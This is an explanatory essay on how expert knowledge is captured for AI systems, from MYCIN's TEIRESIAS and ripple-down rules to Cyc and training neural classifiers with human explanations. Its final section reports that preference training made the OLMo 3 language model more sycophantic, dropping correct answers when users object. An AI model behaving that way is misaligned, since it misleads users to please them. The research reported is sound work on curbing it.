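Digital's configuration experts were willing to help with XCON, but they remembered much of what they knew only when they saw the program make a mistake. Other projects had similar trouble, which became known in the late 1970s as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The claim is that getting knowledge out of experts and into a program is the main limit on building expert systems.

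People usually credit the phrase to Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who argued that a program's performance depends far more on how much specialist knowledge it contains than on how well it reasons. If he was right, progress depends on how fast people can supply that knowledge.

Feigenbaum's group had already run into the problem with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, describes how DENDRAL's programmers first wrote chemical facts directly into its code. One function returned 12 as the atomic weight of carbon, and they had to edit it for each new element or isotope. Storing the facts separately from the code made new ones trivial to add.

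MYCIN's builders went further and kept all the medical knowledge apart from the program that applied it. This helped, but less than they had hoped, because even when a rule was easy to enter, they still had to find out what it should be.

### Was it the expert, the interview or the knowledge?

*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) lists the usual complaints that experts are unavailable, unwilling, or unable to put what they know into words. A company can solve the first two problems with money, but inability is more serious. The best-known evidence for it comes from outside computing. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published descriptions alone, and all that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Collins concluded that some of the skill passes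 between people only through practice and personal contact. But building a laser is partly manual work, so the finding may apply less to someone who interprets test results.

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent years observing expert-system builders, put more of the blame on the interviews. *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) describes builders who treated knowledge as a substance to be extracted from experts. They relied on conversation, usually without training in interviewing, and rarely watched the experts work. People often describe their work differently from how they do it, so a program built this way could match what the expert said and still be wrong.

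The MYCIN team also saw that experts tend to use words suited to a novice, because the knowledge engineer, who interviews them and writes the rules, knows much less about the subject. Those words are probably too crude for solving hard problems.

A third possibility is that written knowledge never settles into a final form, even in a subject that isn't changing. Menzies (1999) argues that this may be so in *Knowledge maintenance*, citing a system whose developers always found one more essential change to make.

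One member of the MYCIN project built a tool to let experts correct the program themselves, which would be enough if the interview were the only problem.

### Following a wrong diagnosis back to a missing rule

Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, which was meant to take the programmer's place between a doctor and MYCIN. In the published dialogue, MYCIN has just considered a patient with a bacterial infection of the blood and reported two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other organisms, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a kind of *Proteus*, are missing. The correction then goes as follows:

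1. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that produced *Pseudomonas*, Rule 184. It applies to rod-shaped bacteria with certain laboratory characteristics when their broader category is unknown. The expert approves the rule but replies that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category, which is Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
2. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that might have established this category and marks the condition that failed in each. One is for meningitis in very young babies and the other for infections caught in hospital. The expert confirms that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule must be missing.
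3. The expert types a new rule in English. If the infection is in the blood and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS, which looks mainly for keywords, turns these two conditions into four, and the expert removes the extra ones.
4. TEIRESIAS compares the rule with existing rules about categories. Those that mention the infection and the site usually also mention how the bacteria entered the body. It offers to add the condition that they entered through the gut, as they had in this patient, and the expert accepts.
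5. TEIRESIAS asks for the reason behind the new rule, stores the answer, and runs the case again.

One new rule corrects all three errors. It lets MYCIN establish the category, so Rule 184 no longer applies. Another rule, which had failed earlier, now uses the category to suggest the two missing organisms.

The strength of this method is that experts respond to a specific mistake. TEIRESIAS showed a doctor one patient, one wrong conclusion and the rules behind it, then prompted for whatever would have prevented the mistake. A broad question, such as what a program should know about blood infections, tends to get a long, general answer. Davis thought that working from a specific mistake would help people state knowledge that nobody had put into words before.

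The dialogue isn't a fair test of that hope, because Davis created the fault by deleting a rule, then acted as the expert who replaced it. It shows that TEIRESIAS could locate a gap that one rule would fill. As Davis acknowledged, working one rule at a time suits the later stages of building a system, when most of the knowledge is already there. TEIRESIAS's comparison with existing rules also assumes that those rules are a good guide. If they are wrong, it may lead the expert to repeat the error.

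In the reason that TEIRESIAS stored, Davis wrote that the system hadn't worked out the category, though it could have, and that this had let Rule 184 reach a wrong conclusion. That helps a maintainer understand why someone added the new rule, which is useful because experts on the project had sometimes been astonished by old rules that seemed to make no sense. But the medical explanation stayed outside the program, like the justifications that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. TEIRESIAS could display the stored reason but couldn't draw any conclusion from it.

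TEIRESIAS also reran only the current case. To find regressions, the MYCIN team had a library of old cases that they could run overnight after a change. The knowledge engineer then discussed any new errors with the expert, changed the rules and ran the cases again. The team thought the time this cycle took was one of the main problems in building an expert system.

The infectious-disease specialists never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the team had assumed that an expert could write a rule without looking at the others or learning how MYCIN would use it. Both assumptions were partly wrong. Some experts had to compare a new rule with similar ones before they could give it a strength such as 0.8, and sometimes they needed to know how the rule would affect the final answer. The team concluded that it had built better tools for knowledge engineers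 than for experts, and that it had underestimated how much intellectual effort it took to build a good set of rules.

### A thyroid system that was never finished

Menzies's example comes from GARVAN-ES1, a system the Garvan Institute in Sydney used to add comments to reports of thyroid blood tests. The comments helped family doctors, who see few unusual thyroid results, decide what to do next. In 1984, GARVAN-ES1 became one of the first four medical expert systems to go into routine use.

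The system kept growing while it was in use. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, report that it eventually had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses, produced some 6,000 interpretations a year, and had become difficult to maintain. Its maintainers could add only about two rules a day. Each rule was easy enough to read, but a small change to one could alter the results of others, so the maintainers spent most of their effort finding out what else a correction had changed.

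XCON had the same difficulty, but much of its upkeep was needed because of new products. The thyroid itself did not change between 1984 and 1990, though laboratories may have changed some of their tests. If Menzies is right that the subject was essentially stable, most of the corrections to the thyroid system must have had a cause other than changes in the subject.

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced the difficulty of writing down expert knowledge to the way experts explain themselves. They concluded that experts justify their decisions and never report how they reached them. The justification depends on who is asking and which alternative they have in mind. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but problems start when a programmer stores it as a general rule without the context.

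The word "never" goes beyond the evidence, which came largely from watching experts maintain one system. People can surely report some of their reasoning at times. But the weaker claim, that an expert's reason is usually an answer to a particular question, is enough to explain why the rules kept needing repair. It also suggests storing the question along with the reason as a remedy.

### A reason that works in only one place

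Compton and Jansen's remedy was ripple-down rules. When the program gets a case wrong, the expert leaves the old rules unchanged and adds a new one at the point where the program went wrong. The program stores the case with the new rule, as a "cornerstone case".

Gaines and Compton give an example from the rebuilt thyroid system. It uses three test results: T3, a thyroid hormone; FTI, an estimate of the available amount of another thyroid hormone; and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The diagnoses have numbers, and 00 means no thyroid disorder. Leaving out some branches, the rules begin like this:

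- Rule 0: always answer 00, unless an exception applies.
  - Rule 1: if T3 and TSH are high, FTI is normal, and the patient takes antithyroid drugs, answer 46.
  - Rule 2: if Rule 1 doesn't apply, and T3 and FTI are low, answer 32, unless an exception applies.
    - Rule 25: if TSH is also high, answer 11.

The program works down the list, and the last rule that applies gives the answer. Four patients, all with low T3 and low FTI, show how the rules grow:

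| Case | TSH | Marked as sick? | Marked as hypothyroid? | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | normal | yes | no | 32 |
| 25 | high | no | no | 11 |
| 41 | high | yes | no | 15 |
| 79 | no result | yes | yes | 14 |

Cases 2 and 25 are the cornerstone cases for the rules with the same numbers. When case 41 arrives, Rule 25 applies and the program answers 11, but the expert wants 15. The program therefore lists how case 41 differs from case 25. Case 41 is marked as sick, has a borderline-high TSH reading in a separate field, and isn't marked as ovulatory. The expert chooses "sick", and the program adds an exception under Rule 25 that answers 15 if the patient is sick. Case 25 isn't marked as sick, so its answer is still 11.

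The program gets case 79 wrong at a different point in the rules. Rule 2 applies but Rule 25 doesn't, because there is no TSH result, so the program answers 32. The expert wants 14, and this time compares the patient with case 2. The new rule requires a missing TSH result and the "hypothyroid" and "sick" marks, and the program tries it only when Rule 2 applies and Rule 25 doesn't. Both patients have the "sick" mark, so it doesn't help separate them, but the expert is free to include it.

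"Because the patient is sick" is a good reason for giving case 41 diagnosis 15 when 11 was right for case 25. It explains only that contrast and would be a bad general rule, because cases 2 and 79 are also marked as sick and have different diagnoses. In an ordinary rule system, someone would have to think of extra conditions to limit where the rule applies, whereas in a ripple-down system the rule's position supplies those conditions.

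A ripple-down rule's position also determines its priority. In XCON, adding a condition to one rule could change its priority over another. A new ripple-down rule can change the answer only for cases that one particular existing rule would otherwise have answered, however many rules the system has.

The check protects only the stored cornerstone cases, though, and the system has probably handled many others correctly without storing them. If some earlier sick patients had correctly received 11 from Rule 25, the new exception would now give them 15. Such regressions can affect only one rule's cases, and an expert who notices one can add another exception.

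The check also cannot distinguish a good reason from a bad one. "Not ovulatory" would have separated case 41 from case 25 just as well as "sick" did. A program that chose at random might have picked it, much as the pneumonia detector used the hospital mark. The method depends on the expert to judge which difference matters medically.

There is some evidence that asking experts how cases differ improves their judgement. *Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton and Kang, 2021) describes a project in which doctors estimated how likely it was that pathology companies were paying kickbacks to family doctors. Their estimates were somewhat inconsistent, but became more consistent when the doctors had to name a feature that distinguished a case from an earlier one before judging it differently.

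### From two rules a day to one every two minutes

Researchers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, replacing its 650 rules with about 550 simpler ones. People could add ten rules an hour, up from two a day. At those rates, 550 rules would take 275 working days by the old method and 55 hours by the new one. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the people rebuilding the system could draw on years of experience with the old one, but that experience alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

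Systems built from scratch are a better test. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to Compton and Kang's book, describes PEIRS, which interpreted many kinds of chemical test at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. It started work with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000. A trainee pathologist built the rules, and a pathologist checked the system's comments before they went out. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to it, not because it had become too complicated to maintain.

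Some of PEIRS's developers then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company whose customers write their own rules after a few days of training. One customer's system grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and at most about ten hours in each later year. That is at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule, which fits the company's figure of a minute or two for a typical rule. The largest system has about 16,000 rules, more than XCON had in 1988. Richards adds that the time per rule did not rise as the system grew, even when it contained thousands of rules.

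XCON already had its group of 12 when it was much smaller than this system, although the group's task was harder and included extending XCON to new machines. Even so, ten hours a year is very little, and it is the best evidence in the old records that correcting a system with reasons can continue to take little work as the system grows.

The figures don't include all the work. The two minutes begin after a pathologist has noticed an error and seen what is unusual about the case. Reading reports to find errors and connecting the rules to a laboratory's computers also take time, and the connection is described in the appendix as a major issue in every installation. Most of the information comes from the company and from Compton, who discloses a small shareholding in it.

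The trend in errors is harder to establish. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2011), in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, used the company's logs to show that experts were still adding knowledge after years of use. So errors, or at least comments that somebody wanted to improve, kept turning up, as Menzies would have predicted. The drop from 28 hours to ten suggests that they became less common. But customers now issue more than 80% of patient-specific reports without a person checking them, so a mistake in one of those reports leads to a new rule only if somebody notices it later. Fewer corrections could therefore mean fewer errors, less checking, or both.

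Rules that people write may also lose less accuracy on data that differs from the original data. In an IBM project that Compton and Kang describe, researchers used addresses from Mumbai to develop several systems for splitting Indian street addresses into their parts. On other Mumbai addresses, ripple-down rules and two statistical methods all had a precision of about 75–80%. On addresses from across India, all the methods did worse, but the ripple-down rules lost much less accuracy. Compton and Kang attribute this to the rule writers' understanding of what an address is. But the ripple-down rules system also used dictionaries and a separate set of rules for each part of the address, so it isn't certain how much of the advantage came from that understanding.

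### Where ripple-down rules struggle

Because each reason applies in only one place, people may have to supply the same reason several times. The original method also allowed only one answer per case. PEIRS used this version, and Compton counts it among the system's limitations. A later version lets several rules apply at once, so a program can classify an animal as both a frog and an amphibian.

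Richards shows how this version can require several repairs for a single case. Suppose one rule identifies frogs by their croak, another identifies them by their diet of flies, and a third identifies leopards by their black spots. A spotted toad that croaks and eats flies triggers all three rules, and the expert has to add an exception to each. In experiments, correcting an error usually took only two or three rules. In commercial versions, the expert writes one exception and the software copies it to the other places.

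The method is also safest when rules don't build on one another. In one extension, the answer from one set of rules can serve as a condition in another. People can then define a concept once and reuse it, but changing the definition may alter answers elsewhere. Richards reports that this made the rules harder to keep consistent. The same kind of hidden dependency made XCON's rules hard to change.

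Most of the successful systems choose among answers that someone can list in advance. Constructing a complex answer is harder. The company Erudine used the method to reproduce the behaviour of old business software, and Compton and Kang suspect that constructing the complex results was a major task for its analysts. They add that this is speculation, since the company reportedly failed because its customers didn't pay.

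Like other expert systems, a ripple-down system can give a confident answer to a case unlike any it has handled. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aimed to make the system signal when it needed help. One approach that Richards described recorded the range of values that had occurred with each diagnosis and warned the pathologist when a new case fell outside it. This produced unnecessary warnings, such as one about the ovulation field in a male patient's record, so people had to write further rules to suppress them.

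Finally, an expert can write an exception only in terms the program can check, so images cause the same difficulty for ripple-down rules as for production rules. Ripple-down rules can be wrapped around another program, whose answer replaces Rule 0, and Compton lists a 2023 study that did this with a machine-learning model for credit risk. Somebody could wrap the pneumonia detector in the same way, use another program to recognise clear lungs and hospital marks, and write an exception for images with both. But the detector would still rely on the mark, so its answer would be just as unreliable in cases no exception covered.

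### Cyc and the attempt to write down everything

Unlike ripple-down rules, which do without a general account of their subject, Cyc aimed to provide one for almost everything. It was the largest attempt to write knowledge down by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in Texas in 1984 to overcome the brittleness of expert systems. Its staff were to write down the everyday knowledge that encyclopaedias omit because every reader already has it, such as the fact that dead people stay dead. A specialist program could then fall back on this knowledge when it met a case outside its rules. Lenat expected that after about ten years Cyc would contain enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

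The work went on for far longer. According to Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, Cyc had about 1.5 million terms and nearly 25 million rules and facts by 2017, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Even if it took 1,500 person-years, each person would have had to add more than 60 rules and facts per working day on average, so many of them were probably simple facts or came in bulk from other sources. The total therefore isn't comparable with XCON's 10,000 rules.

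Cyc's builders also found that they couldn't keep all of its knowledge consistent. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. They therefore divided the knowledge into contexts, called microtheories, each of which only had to be internally consistent. They had set out to write general truths, but they too concluded that a statement may be correct only in its context. Cyc's staff had to decide which context each statement belonged in, whereas a ripple-down rule gets its context automatically from the case that prompted it.

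The project did produce working applications. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used Cyc to let medical researchers search for groups of patients by asking questions in ordinary English. In 2023 Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus defended the approach, arguing that Cyc could show every step behind an answer. They proposed combining it with language models to make the models more trustworthy.

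Critics thought this was too little to show for decades of work. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc a failure because it needed endless additions and couldn't develop by itself. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Cycorp had published too little for outsiders to judge how well Cyc worked. The effort that went into Cyc is therefore much easier to establish than its benefits. But Lenat had set a fairly clear test of success, which was that Cyc would take over most of its own learning. When he died in 2023, there was little public sign that it had done so.

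## Can human explanations change what a neural classifier relies on?

If someone added ripple-down rules to the pneumonia detector, it would still rely on the hospital mark in every case that no exception covered. Explanation supervision is meant to change the network itself by using people's reasons during training.

### Penalising an irrelevant feature

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a term to the loss. A person marks the parts of each training example that shouldn't matter. If the network's output is sensitive to a marked part, the loss goes up, so training pushes the network towards other features. The loss has three terms:

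loss = label error + λ₁ · (sensitivity to marked features)² + λ₂ · (size of the weights)²

The last term is a standard way to keep the weights small, and λ₁ sets how much the reasons count compared with the labels. The researchers measure sensitivity to a feature by how fast the sum of the log predicted probabilities of all the classes changes as the feature changes. Like explanation-based neural networks, the method trains on slopes, but here a person decides which slopes should be zero.

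The toy pneumonia model shows how the penalty works. Let p = σ(lung + 2 · mark), so the weights are 1 and 2. A patient with pneumonia has an X-ray with the hospital mark (mark = 1) and lungs that look only slightly diseased (lung = 0.2). The model correctly gives a high estimate, σ(2.2) or about 0.90, but mostly because of the mark. Without the mark, the estimate would be about 0.55.

A radiologist now marks the second feature as irrelevant. With two classes, the sensitivity is

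∂/∂mark [log p + log(1 − p)] = 2 · (1 − 2p) ≈ −1.60

Squaring this gives a penalty of about 2.56 before scaling by λ₁. The label error is −log 0.90, or about 0.11. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the two terms are about the same size, which here means a λ₁ of about 0.04. The next training step lowers the weight on the mark and slightly raises the weight on the lungs. With the label alone, it would have raised both.

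However, the factor (1 − 2p) makes the penalty vanish when the prediction is 0.5. Suppose another marked X-ray shows very healthy lungs (lung = −2). The mark raises the model's estimate from 0.12 to σ(0) = 0.5, yet the penalty is zero. In this small model, penalties on other X-rays would still push the mark's weight down, because all X-rays share it. A deep network can respond differently to different images, so it might keep relying on the mark in just the cases where its prediction is near 0.5.

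The penalty also covers only small changes to the training images. A network could be insensitive to slight changes in the mark's brightness and still change its answer when the whole mark disappears.

### A grey square that gives away the answer

To test the method, Ross and colleagues planted a false cue in a set of handwritten digits. Each training image had a small grey square in a random corner, and the square's shade depended on the digit. In the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about the level for digits without squares.

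This recovery is impressive, but the researchers had added the squares themselves, so they could mark every one exactly. They also tested how many marked images the method needed, using tiny coloured images in which two rules fitted every label. Without marks, the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. To make it learn the other rule, they had to mark the corners in about 1,000 images (5% of the data), or in 50 if every training batch included some marked images.

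Marking the same shares of the X-rays of Zech and colleagues, at a minute each, would take about 130 hours or five hours, instead of 2,600 for the full set. But those shares may not be enough for X-rays, because the evidence that identifies a hospital is not always in the same place, as the corners of the coloured images are.

People may not know which features to mark. For such cases, Ross and colleagues trained one network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on the features the first had used most. An expert can then choose among the networks instead of annotating examples. On the digits with squares, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy. On other data, the method produced several networks with similar accuracy but different reasons, and somebody still had to decide which reasons were good.

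Accuracy on held-out data can't settle that choice if those data contain the same false cue. It can't be used to set λ₁ either, so the researchers recommend matching the sizes of the two terms.

### Correcting the explanation a model gives

It may be easier for people to criticise a model's explanation than to mark irrelevant features in advance. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, called this explanatory interactive learning and built a method for it, CAIPI. It repeats these steps:

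1. The program chooses an example that is likely to be informative, predicts its label, and highlights the features that contributed most to the prediction.
2. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it.
3. If the label is right but some of the highlighted features are irrelevant, the person points these out.
4. The program makes copies of the example in which it changes the irrelevant features but keeps the label. It adds the copies to its training data and retrains.

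The highlighting comes from LIME, a separate program that alters parts of the input, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

CAIPI's procedure resembles a doctor's dialogue with TEIRESIAS, but it turns the correction into more labelled examples, while TEIRESIAS stored it as a rule. In the toy model, suppose we copy every X-ray, add the mark if it is missing or remove it if it is present, and keep the diagnosis. The marked and unmarked X-rays then show the same lungs and have the same rate of pneumonia, so the best weight for the mark is exactly zero.

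Teso and Kersting tested altered copies of training images on photographs of clothing with the same kind of planted square. A network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more raised it above the 85% achieved with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

The researchers simulated these corrections and assumed they were always right and complete. In a separate study, 17 students watched a program apparently learning to classify small images. When they saw only its predictions, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when its explanations also came to match the rule, and fell to 12% when they didn't. So explanations can help people notice that a program is right for the wrong reason, but the study didn't test whether people would then give good corrections.

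The effect of corrections also depended on the type of classifier. On the coloured images, one type kept using both rules whatever the simulated teacher pointed out. Another, designed to use as few features as possible, moved clearly towards the rule that the corrections favoured.

### Turning sentences into labels

In the studies described so far, people gave their reasons by marking features. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) let annotators write sentences instead. One task was to decide whether a news sentence implied that two people were married. A typical explanation was "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2."

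BabbleLabble uses about 200 grammar templates to turn each sentence into several possible labelling functions, which are small programs that label an example or abstain. It discards any function that gives the wrong answer for the example the person was explaining, gives every example the same label, or duplicates another function. The remaining functions label thousands of new examples. Where they disagree, the system estimates how reliable each one is from how often it conflicts with the others. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the resulting labels.

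Hancock and colleagues compared 30 explanations with different numbers of plain labels on three tasks. The scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

| Task | Score with 30 explanations | Plain labels needed to match it | Best score with plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which people are married | 50.1 | between 3,000 and 10,000 | 55.0, with 10,000 |
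| Which chemicals cause which diseases | 42.3 | between 1,000 and 3,000 | 44.5, with 3,000 |
| Which enzymes act on which proteins | 47.3 | between 150 and 300 | 57.6, with 1,000 |

Collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels. The paper describes its method as 5 to 100 times faster, but that range compares the number of explanations with the number of labels. Because each explanation took about as long as two labels, the saving in annotators' time was at least 50-fold for marriages and about 2.5-fold for proteins. These savings exclude the time spent on 500 explanations that the researchers had collected earlier to decide which phrases the grammar should cover. With enough plain labels, training on them gave better results than using explanations in all three tasks.

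The explanations were useful without being very exact. From 30 explanations about marriage, the grammar produced 156 functions, of which only 10% matched what the annotator meant. The filters kept 19 functions, and 84% of those matched. When the researchers corrected all the remaining misreadings by hand, the average score over the three tasks rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. One annotator's reason was that "husband" came right before the first person's name. A function that checked this was 13.6% accurate, while one that checked the second person's name instead was 66.2% accurate.

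The final classifier learns from the labels that the labelling functions produce, and it can rely on any feature that predicts those labels. In the disease task, it gave a lot of weight to phrases such as "could produce a", which no explanation had mentioned. Using such extra features raised the average score by 4.3 points. But a classifier could also learn a shortcut this way, so the method makes labels easier to get without ensuring that the classifier predicts them for the right reasons.

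### Better explanations without better diagnoses

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested explanation supervision on real X-rays. They expected that training networks to use the right anatomy would also make them work better on new data.

In one experiment, networks had to recognise pneumonia in X-rays taken from either the front or the back. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view. In the test data, most came from the other view, so a network that relied on the view would do worse than chance. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The researchers scored the overlap between these boxes and the regions that most affected each network's answer, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

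| Training method | Diagnosis (AUC) | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask, which also penalizes slopes outside the box, gave the best overlap, but its diagnoses were no better than guessing. ActDiff gave the best diagnoses, though its overlap was slightly lower than with ordinary training. It trains the network to represent each image the same way as a copy in which the pixels outside the box are shuffled.

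GradMask raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.49. The network was no longer consistently misled by the view, but removing this wrong reason hadn't taught it to recognise pneumonia.

GradMask may have worked better than the older penalty partly because its penalty doesn't fall to zero when the prediction is 0.5. It uses the slope of the difference between the two classes' scores, and in the toy model that slope is 2 whatever the prediction.

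A second experiment, on enlarged hearts, was somewhat more favourable. The illness was associated with one hospital in training and with another in testing. The researchers replaced the experts' boxes with a circle that left out the edges of every image, because they had seen differences between the hospitals' images far from the lungs. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 when illness and hospital were unrelated. GradMask and ActDiff reached 0.74 and 0.73, and the regions they relied on overlapped much more with the circle. But with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, the AUC fell to 0.57. Simply shuffling the pixels outside the circle during training gave the best AUC, 0.77, although the regions that network relied on overlapped with the circle about as much as they did after ordinary training.

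Viviano and colleagues concluded that a map of the regions a network relies on is a poor guide to whether it will work elsewhere. They cautioned that their data sets were small, that the differences between training and testing were extreme, and that a misleading cue may lie inside the region marked as relevant. The last problem is especially important for X-rays, because Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital. A radiologist who says that the evidence is in the lungs is giving a reason about disease, but an outline of the lungs records only the location, and the network can still recognise the hospital from the pixels inside it.

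Recent work has not settled whether human explanations change what a classifier relies on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises the concern that training a model's explanations to match human outlines may make them look better without improving its decisions. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human annotations to supervise the difference between a network's maps for two classes. This did not improve performance on the original task, and it helped in only one test of generalisation, detecting synthetic faces, where the AUC rose from 0.602 to 0.651.

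### When an explanation adds nothing

Written explanations avoid the problem with outlines because they can express more than a location, but the model has to be able to use them. Hase and Bansal (2021) studied whether RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, could do so in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*. For each new example, their system retrieved explanations people had given for earlier examples and added them to the model's input.

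The first experiment used an artificial task. Each example was a list of 20 numbers, and the model had to decide, say, whether there were more 80s than 40s. A code at the start of the list determined which numbers to count, and the explanation stated what the code meant. With 5,000 examples, the model was less than 65% accurate without explanations and 98% accurate with retrieved explanations. With 50,000 examples and no explanations, it reached only 87%.

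On three real data sets, however, explanations made no statistically significant difference. The largest had 549,367 explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy was 91.06% without them and 91.41% with them. In another data set, doubling the labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

A true explanation can be of little use for other cases. In one example, the model has to judge whether a sentence about a baby with a guitar implies that the baby is blonde. The human explanation, "Not all babies are blonde," settles this case, but it won't help with a sentence about a football match, and a language model may well have learned it already.

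Hase and Bansal used the puzzle to work out what is needed for explanations to help. The explanations must contain something that the model can't easily infer from the input alone. They must also apply to other examples, and some simple feature must show which ones. The model must be able to interpret them. The part that retrieves explanations and the part that uses them must each be reasonably good before the other can learn from it. The researchers didn't establish which of these conditions the real data sets failed to meet.

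They also used the puzzle to test whether an explanation could steer a model away from a false cue. They added a misleading pair of numbers whose counts always matched the correct pair's during training. Naming the correct pair in the explanation did not make the model more likely to rely on that pair. A person would understand the explanation as an instruction about what to count, but in the model's input it was two more numbers at the end of a list, and nothing in the training data showed what they were for.

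This result is serious for anyone hoping to correct a shortcut with a one-sentence explanation, because the hospital mark is this kind of cue. But it is also the result most likely to depend on the model. Hase and Bansal expected larger language models to learn to interpret explanations from their general training on text, but also to need fewer explanations because they would already know more.

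Some other results were better. In *CLUES*, Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava (2022) trained classifiers for tabular data on written explanations. These classifiers generalised to new tasks up to 18% better, in relative terms, than a baseline without explanations. According to *From Attribution to Action* (2025), Hase and Bansal themselves co-wrote a 2022 study in which supervising which parts of an image models treated as important helped them answer questions about it.

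### Penalising a concept instead of a region

A more recent method applies the penalty inside the network. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, describe it in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They aimed to stop a model relying on a concept, such as the background of a photograph, wherever it appears in the image.

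The researchers trained a network to distinguish land birds from water birds, using 2,066 pictures in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. The network, a small version of the vision model DINOv2, represents each picture as a list of 384 numbers. To find out how it represented the background, they placed 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaged the differences between each bird's two lists. They then penalised the network whenever its answer was sensitive to changes in the direction of that average. This is the method of Ross and colleagues, applied to an internal direction instead of marked pixels.

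The test had four combinations of bird and background. With ordinary training, the network was right 51.6% of the time on the combination where it did worst. With the penalty, this rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how the researchers measured sensitivity. A person needed to supply only 128 pictures, in matched pairs, and didn't have to label the birds in them.

The correction didn't always last. When the researchers penalised a fixed direction, training moved the information about the background to another direction, where the penalty had no effect. They solved this by recalculating the direction every 100 training steps. In one test, recalculating it often enough raised the lowest accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

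*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that answer questions about videos. Fine-tuning made these models better at answering from the text alone. Blocking the directions responsible for this shortcut only at the start let it form again, so the researchers had to block them at every step. This preserved accuracy, while methods that changed the loss reduced both the shortcut and accuracy. The method doesn't use human explanations, but the result suggests that a penalty in the loss may not be the best way to apply them.

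There is also no one obvious part of a network to correct. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in vision models didn't belong to any single layer, and concluded that corrections to particular layers should be tailored to the data and the type of network.

Fel and colleagues also wrote conditional corrections. They trained a classifier to recognise a breed of dog by its tongue when the tongue was visible and otherwise by its ears. Such a correction is much like a production rule, but its conditions are concepts the network has already learned, so nobody had to write a tongue detector. When they covered parts of the image, the classifier's answers changed in a way consistent with the rule.

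### Do the gains hold for large models?

The best evidence for large models comes from the same work. Training OLMo 3, an open language model, on pairs of better and worse replies makes it more sycophantic, meaning here that it is more likely to give up its answer when a user objects. Yet an AI judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of those pairs, and removing suspicious pairs hardly helped.

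Fel and colleagues found a direction for sycophancy inside the model and penalised reliance on it during this training. Sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level, and the model kept nearly all the improvement on other tests. The method worked in models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, with similar penalty strengths for all three. However, it worked with only one of the main ways of measuring sensitivity, even though others had succeeded on the birds. This type of correction can work in large models, but the evidence comes from one team and one kind of behaviour.

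There is less reason to think that explaining individual examples will scale. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), on training robots by demonstration, describes human marking of important regions as costly and prone to error, and uses a vision-language model instead. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) also fully automates the process for image classifiers. It did better than earlier methods that supervised highlighted regions in five tests on unfamiliar kinds of images. Specific concepts worked much better than outlines of the main object. The improvement extended to classes left out of fine-tuning, which suggests that the classifiers had learned more than individual corrections.

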